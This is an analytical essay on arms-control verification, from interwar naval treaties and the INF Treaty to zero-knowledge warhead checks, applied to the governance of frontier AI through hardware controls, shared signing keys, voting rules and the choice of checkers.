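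An arms control deal must make detection likely enough that cheating isn't worth the risk. Its inspections must also not reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 5 if caught, so it expects to lose by cheating once the chance of detection exceeds two-thirds. Intelligence alone detects cheating half the time. Inspections can raise that figure, but every ten percentage points they add also give the inspecting state military information worth 1, and the inspecting state will break the deal if the information is worth more than 3. Inspections can therefore add at most 30 points, and a deal can hold if the chance of detection is between 67 and 80 per cent.

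If intelligence alone detects only 20 per cent of cheating, inspections can safely raise this to 50 per cent at most. That is too low for a deal, although both states would gain from one. Better satellites could make a deal possible by detecting 70 per cent of cheating without inspections. Inspections that revealed half as much information could also make one possible, because they could safely raise detection to 80 per cent.

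Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if inspections gave away nothing useful, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. This result is the best theoretical case for tools that check compliance without exposing secrets. Their appendix shows that the main results also hold when both sides can arm. The model assumes, however, that inspectors never accuse an honest state of cheating, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make deals harder to sustain.

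### Which weapons states agreed to limit

Between the world wars, the naval powers signed treaties in Washington and London that limited their largest warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and reporters could see it. The same governments failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance. But the British Admiralty feared in 1932 that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had dwindled.

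The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on strategic weapons in 1964 but succeeded in similar talks, SALT I, in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had become good enough to monitor compliance. The 1963 treaty on nuclear testing shows the same pattern. According to War on the Rocks, it left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive checks.

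Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied, including Iraq's, account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Nobody can say how much of that arming better inspection would have prevented. They also have less evidence about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, because fewer internal Soviet records are available. Still, the pattern of what states limited and what they left alone fits the theory well.

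### Missile inspections

The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered mobile launchers that could be hidden from satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either.

In the second round, from 1985, the Americans proposed stationing inspectors at a single missile factory. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides knew this would miss some violations but judged that it would catch enough. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, with inspectors watching.

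The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which American intelligence had detected. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The Dutch research centre HCSS (2024) lists the withdrawal among the signs that arms control was deteriorating before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

American officials later dated the first tests to the late 2000s, several years before the public accusation. This supports a complaint by NIPP (2026), an American defence think-tank, that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect negotiations. Wolfsthal (2020), by contrast, argues in *Why Arms Control?* that verified treaties probably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. Both can be right, since a treaty may limit thousands of missiles for decades and still end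 with a violation that nobody reverses.

### Nuclear inspectors in Iraq

Before 1991, the job of IAEA inspectors in Iraq was mainly to account for the nuclear material that the government had declared, so they missed its weapons programme. Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, some of it at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors regularly visited. An undeclared data centre would cause the same gap in coverage in an AI regime.

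After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered its nuclear programme. The IAEA then changed its methods, and in 1992 analysis of samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. In 1997 the agency approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. States that sign it declare more of their activities and let inspectors visit more places and collect environmental samples, but signing is voluntary.

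Inspections in Iraq continued through much of the 1990s. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. By 1996 it had suspended its banned programmes, but it went on obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam's palaces and at the agency that both concealed weapons work and guarded him. Saddam had reason to worry about the inspectors, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

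Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. The United States invaded in 2003 and found none. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. Their evidence does not fully support this, because American intelligence agencies in 2002 attributed the lack of direct evidence of weapons to Iraq's skill at concealment, and a government that reasons this way may not believe an inspection that finds nothing.

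### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the most ambitious inspection system of the major weapons treaties. Its inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, finishing in 2023. They also visit private chemical plants, where companies can cover sensitive equipment.

The inspectors have had much less success with undeclared weapons. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The convention's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin again in 2017. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

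The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

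Members spent 1995 to 2001 negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft, saying it would put military and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats. Laboratories can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons, so inspectors would have needed to see a great deal to learn anything, as the theory predicts.

### Whether tools or political will came first

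The Biological Weapons Convention shows that states will sign a treaty they cannot check if they think they are giving up little. President Nixon, for example, had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests shows that good verification does not guarantee agreement. Its worldwide network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, but the treaty has never taken effect because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not.

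Another testing treaty is better evidence for investing in verification tools. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty for 16 years, partly because of disputes over how to measure Soviet explosions. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) write that this Joint Verification Experiment helped progress on arms control. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990. But relations had already improved by 1988, and the scientists probably would not have visited each other's sites otherwise.

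The INF Treaty also needed both new verification methods and political change. The factory sensor made inspections less intrusive, which supports the claim by Harack and colleagues that new methods helped make the treaty possible. But Soviet political leaders also had to change their minds, which they did when they concluded that their generals resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

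Jane Vaynman's later work puts more weight on such changes. Her 2026 book argues that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes an obstacle that sensors cannot remove. Each government worries that if it seems eager for an agreement, its rival will demand concessions in another dispute, such as the war in Ukraine.

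The record suggests that verification largely determines which limits states can accept once they want some, but seldom makes them want limits. The record therefore supports the premise that checks can remove doubt more than the premise that doubt is what stops rivals from agreeing. It also gives a reason to develop verification tools early. The successful round of INF talks took less than three years, which was long enough for negotiators to devise a factory inspection, but the longer estimates for putting flexHEGs into data centres are four to eight years. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that investing in verification now can shape what is politically possible later.

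### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Past treaties mostly limited missiles, bombers and submarines, which inspectors can count. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science*, negotiators had not dealt with verifying the warheads themselves, partly because doing so might expose classified information. A country that promises to dismantle 500 warheads has to show that they are real without revealing how they work.

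Earlier proposals relied on an "information barrier", such as a computer that measures a warhead and displays only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston object in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers are complex and hard to certify. The host must be sure that the computer does not leak the measurements, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged the light.

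In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the same three researchers propose never measuring the secret at all. The inspector compares each warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one the inspector picked at random from a deployed missile. The procedure has four steps:

1. The host takes two sets of detectors that form bubbles when neutrons hit them. In secret, it preloads both with the "negative" of the reference warhead's neutron image, meaning more bubbles wherever the warhead blocks more neutrons.
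2. The inspector chooses at random which set to place behind the reference warhead and which behind the warhead under test.
3. A machine fires neutrons through both objects, which adds bubbles to the detectors.
4. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the two objects match, every detector shows the same total, apart from random variation.

Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 bubbles. Behind a dense part of the reference warhead, where neutrons would add 1,200 bubbles, the host preloads 3,800. Behind a thinner part, where neutrons would add 3,000, it preloads 2,000. The inspector sees about 5,000 in both places and learns nothing about either. If someone has removed material from the dense part of the test warhead, so that neutrons add 2,000 bubbles there, the total is 5,800. Chance typically changes a total of 5,000 by only about 70, so the extra 800 is obvious. The preloaded numbers need random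 variation too, or the amount of variation in the totals would reveal the design.

A dishonest host could preload one set to match a fake warhead, but it does not know where the inspector will put that set, so it has an even chance of being caught. This resembles the voter's option to challenge a voting machine. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. The test depends on the reference warhead being genuine, because if it is a fake, identical fakes will pass.

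The 2014 results came from computer simulations. A team led by Sébastien Philippe later tested the idea in a laboratory on objects that were not warheads, and Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that the team could compare them without revealing sensitive information. APS's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a 2015 physics newsletter article, said there had been little progress since the original paper and little need for any. No treaty has used the protocol, so here too the tool alone did not bring about an agreement.

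### How AI differs from warheads

AI is easier to check than a warhead in one way, because a developer can commit to a model by publishing its hash, and the verifier then does not need a reference object. If the privacy-preserving methods suggested in Lawfare for a US-China treaty were efficient enough to use at the scale of frontier AI, they would greatly reduce the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

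Inspectors could watch engineers cut up a missile, but they can't confirm that a developer has deleted the last copy of a model. A violator that loses its data centre may still have the weights on a disk elsewhere. Rules on AI therefore have to prevent a dangerous model from being trained, or control the hardware that could run it.

Military and civilian AI also share that hardware. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for states, which want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing valuable civilian ones. A large data centre is hard to hide, like an interwar battleship, but its purpose is hard to judge from outside, like that of an aircraft factory. The comparison with battleships needs some caution, though. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that only one analysis supports their claim that a verifier could detect a site with the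 power of 10,000 H100 chips, and that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment closely enough.

Inspectors in a data centre might also come across military work or other customers' files. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, a deal is harder to reach when secrets are kept in the same place as the thing being checked. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices, and much smaller obstacles to rules on data centres.

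Unlike nuclear warheads, which governments own, most frontier AI models belong to private companies. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that leading companies in the United States and China do not currently give their governments the information that even a channel for reporting incidents would need. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. China's government has broad power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. Chemical inspections have shown that private industry can tolerate an inspection treaty, though a chemical plant usually has less to lose from a visit than an AI company, whose main asset is model weights that could be copied onto a few disks.

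AI also changes faster than missiles do. The INF Treaty defined its missiles by their range, a definition that remained useful for more than 30 years, but better algorithms can make a limit on training computation obsolete within a few years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that there are no universally accepted formal definitions of prohibited AI capabilities. In Coe and Vaynman's model, speed also makes verification harder, because the faster cheating can succeed, the more reliably the other side must be able to detect it.

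Missile negotiators could also agree on equal numbers, or on zero. Rivals in AI have no such measure of parity. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough for the United States to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that their anxiety depends more on how threatening China seems than on measured capabilities. Even if verification showed that China was keeping to a limit, American officials might still feel that they were losing.

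### Joint research by American and Chinese experts

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) applies lessons from past cooperation to the two countries. Its 12 authors come from China, the United States and Europe. The paper examines how governments could turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, a government could replace a promise to develop AI responsibly, which is too vague to check, with a promise to keep every training run below 10²⁶ operations.

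The paper divides ways of checking such claims into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats them as complementary. It also considers how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. The Joint Verification Experiment is an encouraging precedent, because scientists from each side helped test the methods that would later be used on their own country. APS reported a similar argument about the warhead protocol, that a device is easier to inspect if it is fairly simple and both sides developed it together.

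Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, as well as talks with public authorities and industry. Joint research is a realistic place to start because it would not require either government to accept a limit on AI first. But the political conditions are poor. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that experts in China suspect mutual distrust runs too deep for the two leaders to agree on bold new principles. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that a planned system for warning each other of serious AI incidents was not yet in operation in mid-November.

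## Who writes the rules, holds the keys and does the checking

If American and Chinese researchers did agree on a way to check training runs, their governments would still have to decide who sets the limit, who can change it, and who decides whether somebody has broken it. A control regime has to assign five powers:

1. Writing the specification, such as a limit of 10²⁶ operations and the definition of an operation.
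2. Changing the specification when better algorithms or new evidence make it obsolete.
3. Holding the private keys that authorise a change, without which the chips will not install it.
4. Checking whether each party complies.
5. Judging disputes about what the evidence means and what should follow.

A body with several of these powers can abuse them more easily. If it proposes changes and also holds all the keys, it can change the rules immediately. A checker with the keys could install an update that exempts a friendly company, then report that every chip is running the approved rules. A body that writes a vague rule and also judges disputes about it can decide after the event whom the rule covers. Ifft explained that arms-control inspectors report what they find and leave the judgement to governments. But governments can be biased too. The Soviet Union, for example, could have vetoed any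 complaint against it under the Biological Weapons Convention.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies may already have taken over the power to write the rules. Early risk analyses of nuclear systems established how much risk society would accept, but governments have not agreed on a similar level for AI. Meanwhile, they argue, AI companies and AI safety organisations have promoted their own risk tolerances, distorted by a supposed arms race and speculative dangers. Their complaint also applies to much of the work on control regimes, since AI safety organisations and the researchers they fund wrote a good deal of it.

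The powers are hard to separate in practice. Aarne and Petrie expect the software on flexHEG chips to need patches just to keep applying the spirit of the agreed rules. A patch that changes how chips count operations also changes the effective limit, even if the number in the treaty stays the same. Aarne and Petrie's design therefore requires the same signatures for a software update as for a new rule.

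### Combining specifications

Suppose three governments would accept a yearly chance of catastrophe from an AI system of 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and 0.01 per cent respectively. If the system has to satisfy all three, the strictest government sets the limit at 0.01 per cent. No government then has to bear a risk it rejected, but the other two may have to give up systems they consider safe enough, and a government that was behind in AI development could demand an impossibly low limit just to stop the leader. Some requirements can't be combined at all, as when one government insists that companies keep users' questions for inspectors and another forbids it.

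The outcome also depends on what happens when the parties fail to agree. In the example, nobody may run the system until it meets every government's limit, so the strictest government sets the limit. In the main flexHEG design that Aarne and Petrie describe, a new restriction needs every approver's signature, so the most risk-tolerant approver decides, and the limit would be 1 per cent. They also consider an arrangement for the period after a serious accident in which chips would block all large workloads by default and the approvers would add exceptions. Requiring unanimity for those exceptions would favour the strictest approver.

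If the governments vote and choose the middle proposal, they avoid both extremes and set the limit at 0.1 per cent, but the strictest government then faces ten times the risk it accepted. Over 50 years, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent adds up to about 5 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent under the strictest government's limit. The result also depends on who votes and how much each vote counts. A tolerant government with most of the chips can impose the 1 per cent limit if votes are proportional to chips, while a strict government with most of the people can impose 0.01 per cent if they are proportional to population.

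Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count everyone an AI system affects as a stakeholder, and suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent people who lack the technical knowledge to take part. They think the weights given to different groups may have to vary between decisions and should also be set democratically, for instance by a council that experts advise. They would involve stakeholders well before anyone sets a limit on risk, starting with whether to build the system at all. Stakeholders would then influence its training data and objectives, whereas a cap on computation leaves nearly all of these choices to the developer.

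Governments are more likely to bargain than to vote. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard method from economics, multiplies together each party's gain over having no agreement and picks the option with the largest product. The table shows this for two of the governments, using invented values. At first, having no agreement is worth 2 to the tolerant government and 0 to the strict one.

| Yearly limit | Value to tolerant government | Value to strict government | Product of gains | Product if no agreement is worth 5 to the tolerant government |
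|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 8 × 4 = 32 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 8 | 5 × 8 = 40 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| 0.01% | 3 | 10 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Worse than no agreement |

The two governments settle on 0.1 per cent. If the tolerant government then pulls ahead, so that having no agreement is worth 5 to it, they settle on 1 per cent. The danger has not changed, but the tolerant government now has less to lose if the talks fail. The strict government still gains from the deal, but people in other countries bear the same risk without having bargained over it.

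### A limited veto for minorities

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) look for voting rules that protect a minority without letting it block everything. Each voter ranks the options and says which are acceptable. Suppose ten states vote on 100 draft specifications. Under a simple threshold, a draft passes if at least five states accept it, however strongly the others object.

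Their "disapproval veto core" gives a group of objectors blocking power in proportion to its size. Two of the ten states can block a draft if both find it unacceptable and prefer the same set of more than 80 drafts, out of 100, to it. A fifth of the states can therefore block roughly the worst fifth of the drafts. But a draft that hardly anyone accepts can go unblocked if its opponents dislike it for different reasons and rank different drafts below it.

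Under the rule that Dong and colleagues favour, the share of drafts that objectors can block is the number of objecting states divided by the number that accept the draft. Two objectors against eight supporters can block roughly the worst quarter of the drafts (2 ÷ 8), and four against six can block the worst two-thirds. If most states object, they can block any draft.

They tried these rules on 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 cases, the majority threshold accepted at least one answer that a minority could have blocked with its proportional share of the veto. In 52 cases, the disapproval veto core accepted an answer that fewer than half of the voters approved. Neither happened under the combined rule. They also propose a filter that would remove any option somebody rejects if everybody approves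 of another option. In 175 of the 319 cases, everybody approved of at least one answer, though rival governments would probably find such an option less often.

The rules assume that voters report their preferences honestly, but governments bargaining over AI would have good reason to misreport theirs. Whoever draws up the list of options could also weaken the veto by adding options that nobody wants. In the example, two states can block their 19 least favourite drafts out of 100. If somebody adds 25 absurd drafts that every state ranks last, the two states can block 24 of the 125, but all 24 will be absurd ones, so they can no longer block any of the original drafts.

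### What ARIA has funded

Dong and colleagues' work came out of the sociotechnical integration part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. In its original call, ARIA (2024) offered £3.4m to two to six teams for up to 18 months from March 2025, and planned another £1m for later projects on how such systems affect society. The programme, which Ammann now directs, chose six teams. Markus Brill, a co-author of the paper, leads the team working on how to combine people's safety preferences. The AI & Democracy Foundation is studying how the public could deliberate over specifications, and the Institute for Law & AI is working on AI systems that follow the law. The other projects cover governance inside AI companies, better formal models of society, and ways to verify safety without exposing private information.

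Ammann wants specifications to be close to what the people they affect would endorse on reflection. Brill's project has produced useful rules for counting votes, but its tests used surveys and simulated voters. No government has yet used the rules to negotiate a safety specification.

### Sharing the keys

Once the parties agree on a rule, somebody has to authorise the chips to enforce it. In the earlier example, ten governments each held a separate key and seven had to sign. A threshold signature achieves the same thing with a single private key split into shares. For instance, five governments could each hold a share, and any three could jointly produce a valid signature.

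Threshold signatures rely on the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the private key is 42. Somebody chooses a random parabola that equals 42 at x = 0, such as

f(x) = 42 + 3x + 2x²

and gives the five governments its values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 47, 56, 69, 86 and 107. The first three governments can recover the key by calculating 3 × 47 − 3 × 56 + 69 = 42. Two governments cannot, because whatever number they guess, some parabola passes through it and both of their points. Real systems use the same wrap-round arithmetic as zero-knowledge proofs. The holders can create the shares jointly and sign without ever assembling the key, so no one ever knows it.

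A threshold signature normally doesn't reveal which key holders signed. That is a drawback for a treaty, because citizens and other governments will want to know who approved a rule. Separate signatures show who signed, and a chip can easily check five of them.

With either method, the parties have to choose how many holders must sign. Suppose that over some period each holder has a 10 per cent chance of falling under an attacker's control, through theft, bribery or a coup. Each also has a 20 per cent chance of refusing to sign a change that the regime needs. If the holders are independent, the chance that an attacker controls at least three of the five is

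10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent

The table gives the results for each possible requirement.

| Signatures needed | Chance that an attacker can change the rules | Chance that holders block a needed change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Based on these figures, three signatures look like a good compromise. Requiring all five would make an attack almost impossible, but it would also block two-thirds of needed changes, including security fixes.

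Real governments do not act independently. If three of the five holders belong to an alliance that always votes together, an attacker needs to control only the alliance's leader to control the rules, which raises the risk of a successful attack from 0.9 to 10 per cent. The alliance can also block any change by itself, which it does 20 per cent of the time, so the five holders are no safer than one. If four signatures were required, the alliance would need the agreement of at least one of the other two holders. If those two also vote together, the risk of a successful attack falls to 1 per cent, but the two blocs fail to agree on 36 per cent of needed changes.

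If the holders vote as two pairs and a single state, any two of these three groups can supply three signatures. The risk of an attack is then 2.8 per cent, and 10 per cent of needed changes fail. Shared equipment creates the same problem as shared politics. If all five governments keep their keys in the same model of device, one flaw in it could expose every key. The parties should therefore pay more attention to who the holders are, and what they have in common, than to whether the threshold is three or four.

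### Vetoes and expiry dates

Aarne and Petrie propose a small group of major states or blocs that must all sign each new rule. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months. If the group could not agree on a replacement, a smaller number of its members, such as a majority, could extend the current version.

Without that option, one approver could threaten to shut down every chip by refusing to sign. A government that had secretly found a way round the device could make an especially strong threat, because its own chips would keep working. But extensions create another opportunity to cheat. After everyone signed a stricter rule, a government that could extend the old one alone might do so secretly and use it in some of its data centres, where the chips could not detect that a newer version existed.

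Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder but hostage-taking easier. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two could make demands of the third. Chips could instead report which version they were running, although a government might claim that chips it had hidden were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

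The main alternative is to let a large majority of member states change the rules, perhaps with more votes for some states than for others. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject such a system unless each can block a change alone, because the other members could otherwise slow down a type of chip that mainly one state uses, or pressure a leading developer to share its technology. If there are ten votes and a change needs seven, a state must hold four to block it alone, and at most two states could hold that many.

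### Dalrymple's criteria for control

In his flexHEG talk, Dalrymple set conditions for whoever controls the hardware. The hardware's policies should be public, though the tests they require could include confidential material. There should be no secret way to shut down a company's AI service. Approved updates should be able to reach the chips about every ten minutes, so that the authorities could respond to an AI catastrophe. These updates could be broadcast over a one-way link, which the chips could not use to report on their owners. The rules about who must sign updates should be changeable, so that one government or a few could start the system and later share control with many without replacing the chips. An update should also be able to permanently rule out certain future policies.

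Ten minutes is too short for governments to deliberate. They would have to agree in advance on a few emergency measures that fewer key holders could trigger, and each measure would need to expire quickly unless the full group renewed it. That seems workable for a temporary halt to large training runs, but it is also close to the kind of power people fear most, since a government can declare an emergency when there isn't one.

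The path from one party to many is more doubtful. The hardware allows the first government to share control but gives it no reason to. If holding the only key gives that government a large advantage, it has a strong reason to wait. It could also cheat during the handover by splitting its existing key into shares and secretly keeping the original, because nobody could confirm that it had deleted it. To prevent this, the new holders would need to create a new key together, and the chips would have to stop accepting the old one.

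If a group under three-of-five control can change its own membership, three holders could sign an update that removes the other two. Replacing a holder should therefore need more signatures than adjusting a limit. A permanent restriction could also help, for example if the first government programmed its chips to require other countries' signatures after a certain date. However, Aarne and Petrie warn that restrictions on future rules are technically hard to implement. One such restriction would be that no future rule may favour a particular state, but nobody knows how to express that precisely enough for a chip to check.

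### Who could do the checking

Checkers need the expertise to find a violation, enough independence to report it, and enough legitimacy for others to accept the result. The table compares five candidates.

| Checker | Expertise | Independence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| International agency | Has to recruit from a small pool of specialists | Good, unless a few states control its budget | High among its members |
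| Network of national AI institutes | Good in countries that test advanced models | Each institute answers to its own government | Limited to countries in the network |
| Licensed private verifiers | Good if they pay well | Poor if the developer chooses and pays them | Depends on who grants the licence |
| Rival states checking each other | Good in states with advanced AI | Very good as long as they remain rivals | Good between the rivals, weak elsewhere |
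| The public with open tools | Uneven, but includes outside specialists | Very good | High, but only for published evidence |

An international agency is the obvious choice for inspecting buildings, because states already let such agencies inspect nuclear and chemical plants. It would also serve countries that can't afford their own specialists. But it can examine only what its members have agreed to show it, which is why nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's weapons programme before 1991.

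A network of national institutes could start sooner, and its members could repeat one another's tests. But an institute that found a violation by its own country's leading AI company would have to report it against its government's interests. If China or the United States stayed out, the network's findings would carry little weight there. Private verifiers can hire quickly and pay the salaries that AI engineers expect. A regulator should assign them to developers, but whoever grants their licences then has considerable power over what they report.

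Rival states have the strongest motive to check each other closely. But they may exaggerate what they find, so other countries need evidence they can check themselves. Two rivals may also tolerate each other's violations if both benefit. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge a similar limit in their plan for chips with two guarantee processors, one from each bloc. Countries outside the blocs could trust such a chip only if they believed the two blocs would not collude.

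Members of the public can't enter a data centre, but they can check some proofs about a model without seeing the model itself. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose AI model predicts patients' risk from the symptoms they report. The hospital can't publish the model's weights, because they might reveal patients' records. It can still prove that a small change in a patient's report, such as a typing error, would not change the prediction.

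To do this, the hospital's computer finds two straight lines that enclose each curved step in the network's calculation, then uses them to work out upper and lower limits for the final result. Finding good lines takes a long search, which the computer does privately. The zero-knowledge proof only has to show that the lines are valid and that the limits follow from them, and checking a pair of lines takes four comparisons. For a network with 2.9 million weights, Zhong and colleagues generated a proof in five minutes, and anyone could check it in ten seconds.

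Each proof covers small changes to one patient's report, so someone still has to decide which patients to test. A language model with 13 billion weights is about 4,500 times as large as the model these proofs cover. For now, open proofs can supplement inspectors but can't replace them.

A regime can have more than one checker. Rival states could examine the evidence directly, while an international agency inspected the buildings and reported to everyone else. Outsiders could rerun any proofs the parties published. This would cost more than a single agency, but a government that wanted to cheat would have to mislead several groups with different interests.

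### The fear of concentrated power

The machinery that enforces a safety rule can also enforce other rules. If a chip needs seven signatures to train a large model, the seven signatories could withhold them to protect a few favoured companies from competition. Those companies could keep the large models they had trained before the limit took effect, and newcomers could never catch up. A government that issued operating licences for individual chips could switch off an AI system used by a newspaper or an opposition party. This power would become more valuable as people came to depend more on AI for their work.

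Such control could also outlast the people who voted for it. A new parliament can repeal its predecessor's law, but a chip keeps enforcing its rule until enough key-holders, some of whom may be foreign governments, sign a different one. Resisting the rule would be much harder than breaking an ordinary law, because the hardware would stop people before they could act.

Dalrymple gave an example of how much the same technology could control. FlexHEG chips could require a digital token to run an advanced AI agent, and there might be only 50,000 tokens in the world, traded like taxi licences. This would limit the total power of AI systems, as he intended, but the richest companies could dominate the market, and whoever issued the tokens would decide how scarce they were.

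Aarne and Petrie agree that a global regime for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse". But they argue that governments are unlikely to build one unless they believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that governments that believe this will impose some oversight anyway. FlexHEGs could make that oversight more private, more open and less dependent on one country. This comparison is fair if governments choose the version with many key-holders. But the path Dalrymple describes may begin with one government, and a system that stayed at that stage would be as open to abuse as critics fear.

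The simplest safeguard is to let the chips report but not block anything. The key-holders would then have no power to block that they could misuse. Aarne and Petrie point out that owners would always know what they were being asked to prove and could refuse an illegal demand. A government could still punish them for refusing, but it would have to do so openly, through its own courts or police. The drawback is that such a regime can't stop a forbidden training run before it finishes.

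If the chips do block computations, Aarne and Petrie would put the devices only in specialised AI chips, not in phones. The permanent list of basic uses, which no update can remove, could include running anything on small groups of chips with slow outside connections, so that no one could censor small models everywhere. This exemption would not help a university or new company that wanted to do frontier research. The approvers could also add particular models to the list after finding them safe.

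Another option is to make a licence valid if any one of several major states signs it. Disabling an owner's chips would then require all of those states to withhold their signatures. If each of five states had an independent 30 per cent chance of supporting an abusive shutdown, all five would support it only about 0.2 per cent of the time. But a single friendly state could also protect a real violator. Safeguards against abuse nearly always weaken the regime against cheats, so the parties have to decide whether abuse or cheating worries them more.

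States without advanced chips or AI companies may have no part in that decision. Aarne and Petrie want only a few approvers, because a larger group would be slower and more likely to include a very risk-tolerant member. Smaller states could share a seat, but if 150 of them shared one of five seats under a three-of-five rule, any three of the others could outvote them. If all five had to sign, the shared seat would have a veto, but the 150 states would first have to agree on how to use it. A major power could try to win over enough of them to control their vote. Yet many of these states would face the same risk from an AI catastrophe as the states with their own seats.

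They might receive a share of the benefits instead. Dalrymple suggested that chips could keep a powerful model locked until its developer had shared it with every party to the agreement. Each party could then run the model on its own hardware, and the developer could not cut off access later, but the recipients could not retrain it. This is better than renting access from a foreign company, but it still requires suitable hardware and membership in the agreement, and it gives the recipients no say in which models anyone builds.

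According to Aarne and Petrie, a leading state would prefer to keep its lead and promise not to develop weapons that threaten others. States that are falling behind may want a guarantee that the balance of power will stay roughly as it is. They would have to press for this while they still have military or economic influence, because by the time an unforeseen weapon appears they may be too far behind to bargain. A small state with no such influence would have to persuade one of the key-holders to speak for it.

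## What had been promised by late 2026, and who can check it

Companies and governments made many promises about AI in 2026, most far simpler than a regime with shared keys. To judge whether a promise meets the standard of multi-party verifiability, we need to know what its maker claims, what evidence the maker offers, who may examine that evidence, and what happens if the claim is false.

### Promises to pause

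Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A player in a stag hunt behaves the same way when it doubts that the others will cooperate.

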